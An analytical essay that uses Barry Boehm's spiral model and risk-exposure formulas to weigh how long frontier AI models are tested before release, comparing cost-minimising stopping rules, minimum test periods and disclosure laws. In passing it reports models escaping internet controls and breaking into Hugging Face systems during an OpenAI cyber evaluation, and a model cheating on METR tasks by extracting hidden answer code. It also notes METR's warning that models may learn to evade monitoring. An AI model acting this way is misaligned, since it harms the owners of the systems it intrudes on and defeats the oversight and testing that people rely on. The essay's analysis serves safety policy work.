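# Should risk decide how much testing an AI model gets before release?

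## Boehm's rule, and how frontier models are tested and released

In the spiral model of software development, a team decides what to do next, and how much effort to spend on it, based on the risks that remain. Barry Boehm, then chief scientist of the defence systems group at the American company TRW, set out the model in a 1988 article, and companies have since used it to build telecommunications, aerospace and commercial software. The idea is relevant to AI developers, who now decide every few weeks how long and how thoroughly to test a frontier model (a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached) before people use it.

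Suppose a company has two frontier models ready on the same day. One is a small update, slightly better at coding and a little cheaper than the current model. The other is a large advance whose early results in cybersecurity surprised the people who trained it. The company has to decide how many days to test each one. Equal time is easy to announce and check, but it probably gives too much time to the update or too little to the advance. Varying the time requires someone to judge how dangerous each model is before the tests that would show it are finished.

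### From the waterfall to the spiral

A process model is a rule for what a development project does next and for how long. In *A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement*, Boehm (1988) distinguished it from a method, which guides a team through a stage. The crudest process model he described was to write some code and then fix the problems in it. After enough fixes, the code became so tangled that further fixes were very expensive, and even well-designed programs often didn't meet their users' needs.

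In the waterfall model, which dates from 1970, a team settles the requirements, then the design, then writes the code and tests it, completing the documents for each stage before starting the next. Feedback is possible, mostly between neighbouring stages. Boehm thought this was the most effective way to build a compiler or a secure operating system. It worked badly for interactive programs, because teams wrote elaborate specifications for screens and decision aids that they did not yet understand, and then built large quantities of code that nobody could use. Osterweil (2011), in *A Process Programmer Looks at the Spiral Model*, attributed the trouble to the waterfall's limited use of iteration, because people who build anything complex have to reconsider earlier decisions in the light of later ones.

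*Spiral Development* (Boehm, 2000) describes how, in the early 1980s, TRW and a government customer agreed in a contract that an information system for more than a thousand users must respond in under one second. After 2,000 pages of requirements, the architects found that only a highly customised design could do this, at a cost of nearly $100 million. The two sides then built a prototype and learned that a four-second response would satisfy users 90 per cent of the time. Relaxing the requirement cut the development cost to $30 million.

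Under the spiral model, the prototype would have come first. A project repeats one cycle, at growing expense. The team begins by setting out its objectives for one part of the product, the alternative ways of reaching them, and the constraints. It compares the alternatives, identifies the uncertainties that could make the project fail, and picks an economical way to reduce them, such as a prototype, a simulation, a benchmark, or a round of interviews. The remaining risks determine the next piece of work. At the end of the cycle, the people with a stake in the product review the results and the plan for the next cycle, then either commit to proceeding or stop.

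Boehm's worked example was a TRW project to make the company's programmers more productive. Five people worked part-time on the first round for two or three months. The objective was vague (raise productivity significantly, at reasonable cost) and the alternatives ranged from better tools to better offices. The main risks were that no available improvement would be large, or that the large ones would clash with the way TRW worked. Interviews, a cost model and a look at unusually productive past projects suggested that real gains were possible. The team also ruled out a single shared computer system, because TRW had to support projects at different levels of security classification. The company committed six times as much labour to a second round based on this evidence, with the more specific target of doubling productivity in five years for $10,000 a person. Boehm later compared this process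 to stud poker, where a player pays to see a little more and can fold at any round.

In the 2000 report Boehm listed six properties, or invariants, that every genuine spiral project has. Two of them matter for testing. Risk determines the level of effort a team gives each activity in a cycle, so there is no standard amount of prototyping or testing. Risk also determines the degree of detail in what the team produces. For one of the tools in the productivity project, TRW's designers worked out the effects of the "undo" options in full, because a mistake there would have serious consequences, but did almost no design work on most of the help messages. For an AI model, the level of effort is the number of weeks and testers, and the degree of detail is how thoroughly the testers examine each danger.

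Boehm called the spiral a "risk-driven process model generator" because different risks lead to different processes. The waterfall is one process it can generate, and Boehm gave six conditions for that: the team can know the requirements in advance, the requirements hide no serious unresolved risk, they will not change much, they suit everyone with a stake, the right architecture is well understood, and there is time to go step by step. When all six hold, it would be risky *not* to specify everything first. Boehm's rule therefore recommends a fixed pipeline for familiar work with few unknowns. In such a pipeline, every system goes through the same steps for the same time, whatever its risk. It is doubtful that a frontier model is ever familiar in that sense, since its developers find out much of what it can do by testing it.

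To compare risks Boehm used risk exposure, the probability of a loss multiplied by its size:

Risk exposure = Probability (loss) × Size (loss)

Boehm's formula gives the same risk exposure, $20,000, for a 2 per cent chance of losing $1 million and a 20 per cent chance of losing $100,000. He applied it to testing by looking for the point at which the combined exposure from defects and a late launch is lowest. This requires someone to estimate the probabilities and the sizes of the losses. In 1988 Boehm listed reliance on risk-assessment expertise among the spiral model's three main difficulties. He warned that an inexperienced team may elaborate the parts it understands, neglect the dangerous ones, and enjoy "an illusion of progress" while heading for disaster.

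### The life of a frontier model

Developers begin building a frontier model with pretraining, in which they train a very large network on a broad mass of text and other data. This produces a base model that has wide abilities but is unrefined. *Beyond Pre-Training* (2026) describes the next stage, post-training, as an iterative process of preparing datasets, fine-tuning, alignment and safety validation. Alignment means making a system behave as its developers intend and stay responsive to human oversight. Much of post-training now consists of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that earns high scores.

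Testing starts here, well before release, because a model with access to tools can do damage from inside the laboratory. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, models at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, got round controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. The testers at this stage are mostly the developer's own staff and automated monitors. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases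 for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

OpenAI now divides the whole sequence into research, internal deployment and external deployment, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. That is close to Boehm's review and commitment to proceed. OpenAI's August statement says the company also adapts its safeguards to "each model's capabilities, operating environment, and level of risk". This applies Boehm's principle to safeguards, but not yet to the number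 of weeks spent testing.

Most of the formal testing consists of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the report issued with the model, shows the range. Anthropic tested capability in areas where misuse could be catastrophic, including whether the model could help somebody make a known or novel chemical or biological weapon, and how well it could attack computer systems. It measured how far the model might speed up AI research. It examined behaviour, including alignment and the model's tendency to follow malicious instructions planted in material it reads while working as an agent. It also tested whether users could talk the model past its safeguards.

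Outside testers usually see less. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and ran five tasks, mainly to judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. It did not try to establish whether the model was aligned. Three weeks earlier, METR (2026) also had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, but relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member.

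The two cases resemble the pair of models imagined above. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 presented it as a model that advances the frontier, while Opus 5.5 was officially an upgrade to Opus 5. The outside tester got the same amount of time with both, which looks like a fixed pipeline, at least for this part of the testing. But varying the time by label would have been no better, since Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations.

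Outsiders also do not always test the finished product. METR (2026) published observations of an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2, dating from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the model's release. Outside assessors are starting to work more closely with developers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire who evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

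Internal deployment is the use of a model by its own developer, often before anyone outside has access. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) found in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that it typically lasts weeks or months. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for roughly six months before releasing it. For GPT-5, the figure on record is the three weeks METR had the model before release, but OpenAI's own testing may have run longer.

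The dangers change at this point, because employees give the model real work and real access. At OpenAI that includes the internet, the company's Slack and its source code, 日本時事新聞 reported. Delaney and colleagues name three harms to look for: sabotage of the company's AI research, catastrophic misuse by insiders, and theft of the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Either an employee or a model acting on its own could cause some of these. Before staff use begins, OpenAI therefore tests whether a model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions, partly by replaying records of earlier coding work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) likewise includes a review before internal deployment. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use.

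Some models then go to a few outsiders first. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how the company gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers in June 2026. On the same day, it released the same underlying model to everyone as Fable 5, with safeguards that passed queries on some topics to a weaker model. Limited and public release can therefore happen at the same time. Testers now mainly fear deliberate misuse by people the developer does not know.

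Before a public release, OpenAI runs further safety evaluations, uses automated attacks to recheck the model's robustness, and re-examines the alerts from internal use. Outside parties test its most capable models. The company has held back models at this stage, including GPT-6.1 Astra. After release, its staff and AI agents look for misbehaviour by the model and for users who are attempting cyberattacks, seeking help with biological weapons or copying the model's abilities. Company safety policies commonly include timelines for evaluation during training, before deployment and after it, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

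Much of this later scrutiny is lost when a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that nobody can reliably trace the versions of such a model once they spread. Much more of the testing therefore has to happen before release.

Each update starts the sequence again, and updates come quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The gaps were twelve and ten weeks. At that pace, an extra month of testing uses up a third or more of the time before a successor arrives, so the delay cost, meaning the loss from each day a company postpones a release, is not trivial.

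There are roughly five views on how to decide the amount of testing. The most direct application of Boehm's rule is to test until the total expected loss from harm and delay is as low as possible. Supporters of a minimum test period would test every frontier model for at least that long, whatever its estimated risk, because the estimate may be wrong. Supporters of risk tiers would sort models into classes and require a set of tests and safeguards for each class. Supporters of a risk limit would set a level of risk above which nobody may train, use or release a model. The developer would have to keep testing and adding safeguards until it could show that the residual risk, the risk left after both, was below that level. Others would shift much of the effort into closely watched internal use and then staged release, which gives access to a few users first and to more as evidence comes in.

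## The case for testing until total expected loss is lowest

Testing a product too little leaves faults that hurt customers and profits, while testing it too much gives competitors time to catch up and keeps a useful product from the people who want it. One way to balance the two mistakes is to put a price on each and choose the length of testing that minimizes the total.

### The pre-ship testing curve

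Boehm gave the standard example in the 2000 report, where a company has to decide when to ship a product. It stands to lose money from defects and from a late launch, and he measured both as risk exposure. Each defect that testers find lowers the exposure from defects, because others are less likely to remain and the damage still to come is smaller. Delay raises the exposure from a late launch, because a competitor becomes more likely to enter the market and the company earns less on the share it keeps.

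The sum of the two exposures falls during early testing, reaches a minimum and then rises. The company should stop testing at that minimum. Boehm wrote that this point comes considerably sooner for a dot-com company than for a safety-critical product such as a nuclear power plant. A faulty website can usually be fixed the same day, and its owner may lose the market by waiting a few months. A fault in a reactor can kill people, and the reactor's customers have few alternatives. The rule's main attraction over a fixed pipeline is that it gives such different products very different test periods.

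Boehm said that to draw the curve, an organisation needs a fair amount of calibrated experience, meaning records of how likely and how large its losses have been after different amounts of testing and delay. Some of this information comes from ordinary accounting, though the probability of a loss is harder to find than its size. *Automating Value-Based Software Engineering (VBSE)* (Boehm, 2004), a conference keynote, listed the revenue that companies lost for each hour their systems were down: $275,000 at Intel, $27,000 at Amazon and $3,000 at eBay.

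### A formula for the stopping day

A simple equation reproduces the shape of the curve. Let A be the expected loss if the company releases the product today, with no further testing. Suppose that testing, together with the repairs that follow it, removes the remaining expected loss at a constant rate k per day, and that each day of delay costs c. After t days:

Total expected loss = A·e^(−kt) + ct

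At that point, one more day of testing removes about kA·e^(−kt) of expected loss and costs c. Testing is worth continuing for as long as the first amount is larger than the second. They are equal when e^(−kt) = c/(kA), so the best stopping time is:

t = ln(kA/c) / k

If kA is smaller than c at the outset, even the first day costs more than it saves, and the best t is zero.

For a product with A = $10 million, k = 0.05 (testing removes about 5 per cent of the remaining expected loss each day) and c = $0.1 million, kA/c is 5. The natural logarithm of 5 is about 1.61, and dividing that by 0.05 gives about 32 days of testing.

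| Days of testing | Expected loss remaining | Cost of delay | Total | Loss removed by one more day, per dollar of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.0 million | $0 | $10.0 million | $5.00 |
| 14 | $5.0 million | $1.4 million | $6.4 million | $2.50 |
| 32 | $2.0 million | $3.2 million | $5.2 million | $1.00 |
| 60 | $0.5 million | $6.0 million | $6.5 million | $0.25 |

The company that tests for 60 days has a safer product than the one that stops at 32, but the extra 28 days cost it $2.8 million in delay and reduced its expected loss by only $1.5 million.

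Because of the logarithm, test time grows much more slowly than danger. Doubling A adds about 14 days, whatever A was to begin with, and a product ten times as dangerous as the one in the table needs 78 days. Moderate errors in estimating A therefore raise the total expected loss only slightly. If A is really $20 million but the company believes it is $10 million, it stops after 32 days and its total expected loss is $7.2 million. With the right estimate it would have tested for 46 days, for a total of $6.6 million, so underestimating A by half raises the total by less than 10 per cent. A tenfold underestimate, however, more than doubles the total, from $9.8 million to $23.2 million.

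The expected loss that remains on the stopping day is always c/k, here $2 million, however large A was. One advantage of the rule is that a company following it releases dangerous and harmless products with the same expected loss remaining, provided that each needed some testing, and tests the dangerous ones for longer. A drawback is that the remaining loss rises with c, so a company that loses twice as much from each day of waiting will release with twice the expected loss. The losses in Boehm's example are also only the company's own lost profits, so harm to outsiders is left out unless somebody adds it to A.

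Better tests usually allow an earlier release. If k doubles to 0.1, the stopping time falls from 32 days to 23 and the total expected loss falls from $5.2 million to $3.3 million. Faults that no available test can find add a constant to the total but do not change the stopping day.

### Which tests to run first

A developer also has to choose among tests, and the usual measure for that is risk reduction leverage, the risk removed per dollar spent:

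Risk reduction leverage = (Risk exposure before − Risk exposure after) / Cost of the reduction

*Software Risk Management* (Boehm, 1991) describes a $20 million satellite experiment whose software had an estimated 40 per cent chance of containing an error that would destroy the whole investment, a risk exposure of $8 million. The manager could help the programmers adopt better methods at no extra cost, which he expected to cut the chance of a fatal error to 10 per cent and the exposure to $2 million. Or he could pay a contractor $500,000 to check the software independently, which would cut the chance to 4 per cent and the exposure to $0.8 million. The contractor would remove $1.2 million more risk than the free option for $500,000, a leverage of 2.4, so hiring the contractor is worthwhile.

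Boehm also worked out how wrong the estimates could be before the choice changed. The contractor would stop being the better option if the price were above $1.2 million, or if the check could not get the chance of an error below 7.5 per cent. A manager who is unsure of the exact figures may still be confident that both are below those limits.

The stopping rule applies the same idea to time. The last column of the table above shows the leverage of one more day of testing, and the company stops when it falls to 1. A developer with several kinds of test available runs those with the highest leverage first, and stops when no remaining test would remove more than a dollar of expected loss per dollar spent.

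The order in which a team runs its tests matters a good deal. In the 2004 keynote, Boehm imagined a tool that halves the cost of running a set of tests and is priced at 30 per cent of the original test budget. A customer who runs every test ends up 20 per cent ahead. But the tool treats all tests as equally valuable, and Boehm cited data on a billing system in which a fifth of the features accounted for four fifths of the value. A team without the tool that ran only the most valuable 30 per cent of its tests would spend 30 per cent of the budget, obtain 88 per cent of the value and come out 58 per cent ahead. Running the remaining tests would use up that whole gain and find little of importance.

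Some experimental evidence supports this. *A value-based review process for prioritizing artifacts* (2011) compared 22 projects in which graduate students built online services for real clients over two years. Reviewers who ranked documents by importance, risk, dependency and how much work they took to check caught high-impact problems earlier and got more from their effort. These were student teams reviewing documents, so the result lends only modest support to claims about testing in industry, and even less to claims about testing AI.

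A team without usable probabilities can still rank its risks on rough scales. For the satellite, the 1991 article scored both probability and loss from 0 to 10. Two faults in the monitoring software had the same probability, 5, but the fault that would report an unsafe condition as safe had an exposure of 45, while the opposite fault scored 15. Another risk, that the features meant to keep the system running after a fault would slow it too much, had a probability between 4 and 8, so its exposure ranged from a moderate 28 to 56, which would put it at the top of the list. Boehm advised buying information about such a risk early, in this case with a ten-week prototype costing $70,000. An AI developer that suspects a new model has a dangerous ability, but doesn't know how strong it is, is in much the same position, and that uncertainty is itself a reason to test the ability first.

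### Huang and Boehm's estimates

In *How Much Software Quality Investment Is Enough* (2006), Huang and Boehm turned the sketch of the curve into a procedure for deciding when to stop testing and release. They combined the existing models COCOMO II, which estimates a software project's cost, and COQUALMO, which estimates its quality. Their earlier conference paper, *Determining how much software assurance is enough* (2005), applied the same models to an early start-up, a routine business operation and a high-finance company.

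Boehm had already presented figures for three such companies in the 2004 keynote. He assumed programmers introduce 60 defects per thousand lines of code. A serious defect costs the finance company three times as much as the ordinary commercial company, and the start-up a third as much. As testing proceeds, the probability and size of the loss from defects fall. The loss from delay is the same for all three companies and roughly triples at each step. The totals below are his probabilities multiplied by his loss sizes, plus the loss from delay. They are scaled so that 1 is the commercial company's expected loss from defects with no added testing.

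| Added test time | Start-up | Commercial company | Finance company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.34 | 1.01 | 3.01 |
| 12% | **0.12** | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| 22% | **0.12** | **0.17** | **0.32** |
| 34% | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 54% | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 |

The commercial and finance companies both do best at 22 per cent, though the finance company does almost as well at 34. The start-up does about equally well at 12 and 22 per cent. Five points are too few to locate the minimum exactly, but the pattern matches the logarithm in the formula, because defects cost the finance company nine times as much as the start-up and its best test period is only somewhat longer. The effect of skipping the extra testing differs much more, costing the finance company more than nine times its lowest total and the start-up about three times.

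Boehm also calculated what happens if the finance company runs its tests without regard to their value. The best amount of added test time rises from 22 to 34 per cent, and the lowest total expected loss rises from 0.32 to 0.42.

These figures also allow a rough check on the assumption that the rate k is constant. In Boehm's table the probability of a loss falls by about half at each step, from 1 to 0.475, 0.24, 0.125 and 0.06. The first three steps each take 10 or 12 percentage points of test time, so a constant rate fits them well. The last takes 20 points, which means that testing has become less productive. The National Academies' *Critical Code* (2010) reproduces figures by the software researcher Capers Jones that suggest testing becomes more productive instead. Projects that devoted 39 per cent of their effort to testing left 10 per cent of defects in place, those that devoted 48 per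 cent left 4 per cent, and those that devoted 58 per cent left 0.1 per cent, so the proportional drop was steepest at the end. A constant rate looks like a reasonable middle assumption, but the two sets of figures disagree about long test periods, which a dangerous product would need.

The larger weakness is in the inputs. Cost models can be fitted to past projects (COCOMO II rests on 161 of them), but the loss sizes in the table are stylised profiles of three types of company. The calculation shows where total expected loss is lowest if the inputs are right, but it does not compare companies that followed the rule with companies that did not. Boehm never claimed that the inputs would be easy to obtain. In *Software Risk Management*, an introduction to a journal issue on the subject, Boehm and DeMarco (1997) included guidelines for deciding how much risk reduction is enough in a list of work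 the field had yet to finish. Eight years later, *Determining how much software assurance is enough* acknowledged that the probabilities and sizes of loss are sometimes difficult to quantify.

### Two models, unequal time

The strongest reason to use the rule for AI applies when a developer has several models to test. Suppose that releasing the small update untested carries an expected loss of $3 million, and releasing the large advance untested carries one of $100 million, with k and c as before. Under the rule, the developer tests the update for 8 days and the advance for 78, and the total expected loss for the pair is $12.6 million.

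If the company has to give both models the same testing time, the best common period is 65 days, and the total rises to $17.0 million even though the company does 130 days of testing instead of 86. The 57 extra days on the update cost $5.7 million in delay and remove less than $2 million of expected loss. The advance, meanwhile, goes out 13 days too early. *The Incremental Commitment Spiral Model* (Boehm, Lane and colleagues, 2014) compares uniform processes of this kind to the bed of Procrustes, the innkeeper in Greek myth who stretched his guests or cut them down to fit it.

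The comparison probably understates the waste, because c in this example covers only delay. Few people can judge whether a model would help somebody build a biological weapon or sabotage a research programme, and they have less time to test the advance if they spend a week on a minor update. METR spent equal time on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which may have been sensible for two such similar models, but a rule of equal time would have required the same split for two very different ones.

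Delay can also leave people less safe. When an update repairs a weakness in the current model, customers keep using the weaker version while the company tests the new one. The harm they suffer in the meantime belongs in c and shortens the best test period, but a uniform wait would stay the same length regardless.

Frontier developers may be better placed to collect calibrated experience than most of Boehm's clients were. They release new versions often, and for each one a company can record what its testers found on each day of testing and what its users found afterwards. After a few releases it should have a reasonable estimate of k for common failures, such as users getting around a model's safeguards with prompts. It will have no such record for a catastrophe, so it will have to guess the probability and the size of the loss that go into A, if anyone can put a finite figure on that loss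 at all.

### When the answer should be no

Even with perfect inputs, the curve shows only when to stop testing, not whether to release the product afterwards. Suppose the tests are poor, and k in the first example falls to 0.01. One day of testing then removes $0.1 million of expected loss and costs $0.1 million, so the best stopping time is zero. Under the formula, the company would release at once, with the full $10 million of expected loss outstanding, because testing would not lower the total. Deciding whether the product is worth that loss requires knowing the benefit of releasing it, which the equation includes only as a cost of delay.

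Boehm's later work supplies part of an answer. The Incremental Commitment Spiral Model, which he developed with several colleagues and which the National Academies' *Human-System Integration in the System Development Process* (2007) set out in an early form, keeps the cycles and reviews of the original spiral. At each review, the people with a stake in the project now judge the outstanding risk and choose one of four outcomes:

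- If the risk is negligible, the project can skip the next phase's analysis and move ahead.
- If the risk is acceptable, the project proceeds to the next phase.
- If the risk is high but the team can address it, the team does more work and comes back.
- If the risk is too high and the team cannot address it, the project changes its scope or stops.

For a frontier model, these could correspond to releasing a trivial update after a brief check, moving a model from internal to external use, sending it back for more tests and safeguards, and withholding it. The first and last are the important additions. With them, a minor update can finish testing early, and a model that nobody knows how to make safe is not released merely because more testing would no longer lower total expected loss.

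At these reviews, according to Boehm, Lane and colleagues, the developer supplies evidence that the system will work as planned, independent experts check it, and any missing evidence counts as a risk. An AI company that had not tested whether its model could attack computer systems would therefore have to treat the gap as a risk, not a clean result. In his foreword to the book, the computer scientist Frederick Brooks called the formal risk assessments the most important addition to the original spiral. The second most important was the instruction that everyone with a stake should regularly consider abandoning the project.

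The book illustrates this with a hypothetical government programme that combines features of real ones. After an impressive demonstration in which one operator controlled four drones, officials sign a contract for the whole system. They get a system in which each operator controls one drone, after 80 months and $3 billion. In the alternative version, officials first spend $25 million on four competing prototypes and test them in bad conditions, with failed communications and corrupted data. They learn at the first review that four drones per operator is unrealistic, reduce their ambitions, and have a working system after 42 months for $1 billion. The hypothetical is not evidence of how often such reviews succeed, but it helps show why the option to change course is worth most at the start, when little money has been spent.

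The fourth outcome only partly fills the gap. The book's chart of the four outcomes labels one level of risk "too high" but gives no figure, so the people at the review have to decide which risks belong there. At an AI company under pressure to release, those people would be setting the standard in the same meeting where they apply it.

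## The case for one minimum test period for every frontier model

The people who estimate a model's risk usually work for the company that wants to release it. Under the rule of lowest total expected loss, a lower estimate means an earlier release. With the numbers used above, a developer that puts the expected loss from the large advance at $10 million rather than $100 million will test it for 32 days instead of 78. Even an honest developer may choose the lower figure, since it has a commercial reason to prefer it and both figures may be defensible when a catastrophe has no precedent.

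A minimum test period limits the harm from underestimating a model's danger. Every covered model gets at least, say, 28 days of testing, and the developer can test for longer if it thinks the danger warrants it. Giving the update and the advance 65 days each raised the total expected loss from $12.6 million to $17.0 million. A 28-day minimum raises it to only $13.4 million, with the update waiting 28 days instead of 8 and the advance still getting its 78.

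### What the extra days buy

The additional $0.7 million is insurance against misjudging the update's risk. If the update is as dangerous as the advance and the company has missed this, the total expected loss is about $67.5 million if it releases the model after 8 days and $27.5 million if it releases it after 28. The floor pays for itself if the chance of such a mistake exceeds roughly 1.8 per cent. This assumes that testers find faults just as quickly in a model they believe to be minor. That is probably optimistic, because they may not run the tests that would show the danger.

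A minimum test period may also reveal risks that nobody thought to estimate. A company can estimate only the risks it has listed, but a tester with more time may find others. Some faults also take time to appear. If a model fails only after working continuously on one task for a week, a three-day test will miss the fault, however many people run it.

A fixed period is also easier to enforce. An outsider who wants to dispute a risk estimate needs the company's data and some expertise in biology or computer security. To check a minimum period, the outsider needs only the period's start and end dates and proof that the company released the version it tested. If the minimum applies to every competitor, no company can gain a lead by testing for less time, which reduces the disadvantage of delaying a release. If only some companies observe the minimum, they fall behind the others.

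### How long outside testers have had

Most published figures are well below four weeks. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* compiles quotes from the companies' system cards and the evaluators' reports. It is based on research by Claude Opus 4.6, with spot checks and corrections. The table combines its main recent figures with METR's for the two Anthropic models of September 2026.

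| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks (OpenAI's system card gives 15 days) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
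| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

These figures may not be typical, because many developers have used outside testers without disclosing how long the testers had. They also leave out the developers' own testing. GPT-5 comes closest to a four-week period. METR received a first version on 10 July 2025 and reported preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. That period contains 20 business days, but the evaluation took only three of the four weeks, and it is unclear whether METR kept its access until the end.

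Supporters of a minimum period are most likely to cite the case of Claude Opus 4.6. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had three working days to test the model. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had one week. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, received one version on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. According to the system card quoted in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, Apollo expected to need a significant amount of time to develop the necessary experiments and decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on 5 February.

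Apollo's decision is good evidence that the schedule was too short for the work, but weaker evidence for any particular minimum, since "a significant amount of time" could easily mean more than four weeks. A minimum period also would not have obliged Anthropic to wait for Apollo's verdict unless the rule required a verdict too.

A short test period limits the kinds of tests evaluators can run as well as the number. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. They can run public benchmarks and try known ways round the safeguards. They usually cannot design a new test, adapt an old one to the model, build the software that lets the model work as an agent, or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons.

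In June, METR (2026) tried to get a quick upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities using a small set of tasks, including 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model did too well for the results to establish a limit, and METR concluded that it would need to develop more hard tasks to set one by testing alone. Evaluators can write such tasks before a model arrives, but they have to hire people and reserve computing time to do it. That would be easier to plan with a guaranteed test period than with a week's access at short notice.

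### Twenty business days

The best-known figure for a minimum test period comes from the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers the most advanced general-purpose models, and its chairs drafted it assuming that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

An appendix to the code says that evaluation teams must have enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. How much time is enough depends on the risk, the method of testing and how new that method is. As an example, the appendix says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. These provisions apply to the company's own testers and to any independent testers the code calls for.

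Charnock and colleagues describe this as a requirement to provide at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but the code's wording is looser. A company that gave its testers ten days would probably have to explain why that was adequate, but it would not automatically have broken the code. The drafters set firm deadlines elsewhere. For instance, a company must have confirmed its safety framework, the document describing how it manages serious risks, at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market. For testing, they set a benchmark that companies can depart from, and the appendix includes no calculation showing why the number is 20 rather than 15 or 30.

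AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, applies the same number to a narrower set of models. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes it as saying that at least 20 business days are "often necessary" when evaluators assess "substantially novel systems". A routine update might not qualify. Both documents support four weeks as a sensible default for unfamiliar models, but neither sets one minimum for every frontier model.

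One objection to any minimum number of days is that very little testing may happen in that time. METR still called its evaluation of Opus 5.5 preliminary after ten business days. A company could also satisfy a 20-day rule by giving one evaluator a slow connection to the model and no information about it. The EU code therefore lists what else testers need: suitable access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, past test results, enough computing power for repeat runs, sufficient staff, and engineers who can spot a software bug that makes the model look weaker than it is. Without these conditions, which are harder to check than a date, a minimum period does little to ensure adequate testing.

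More testing time would not settle every question. METR (2026) tried to measure how long software tasks can be, in hours of human work, before OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fails half of them. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 if they counted as successes. Extra days with the same tasks would not have settled how to count the cheating. METR also warned that further training might teach models to evade monitoring, and that checking for this requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which traditional pre-release evaluations do not provide. A supporter of a minimum period can accept all of this and still argue that three days is too short, even for testers with good access.

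Companies may treat the minimum as the normal amount of testing, which would be a more serious problem. If the developer in the example also stops testing the large advance after 28 days, the total expected loss from that model rises from $9.8 million to $27.5 million. That increase is far more than the minimum costs on the update. The minimum helps only if something else, such as the developer's own risk estimate or a regulator, keeps the dangerous models in testing for longer.

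### A duty to publish

State laws in California and New York rely on disclosure instead. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published safety frameworks and other disclosures.

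*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, explains the thinking behind SB 53. The law relies on companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives government bodies powers to verify their claims. This produces information that lawmakers can use in later laws. But the duty to report doesn't set a minimum test period, so a company could meet it by testing a model for three days and publishing an accurate account of the results. SB 53 does require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a company that wrote a minimum period into its framework would have to observe it, at least until it changed the framework.

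### Wang's proposal, step by step

The most detailed recent plan for a fixed wait applies before a company's own staff start using the model. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, Anna Wang (2026) proposes that a legislature set a number of calendar days, X, during which a developer may use a new model internally for safety testing only.

During training, the developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at a given moment. For each checkpoint it wants to use, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, and files the hash with an auditor. The test period of X days starts with that filing. If X is 10 and the developer files on 1 March, its staff can test the checkpoint immediately but cannot give it ordinary work until 11 March. They may continue training the checkpoint during the wait. Wang considered blocking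 the training of the next checkpoint as well, but thought that developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing and that improvements in training methods would accumulate during the delay.
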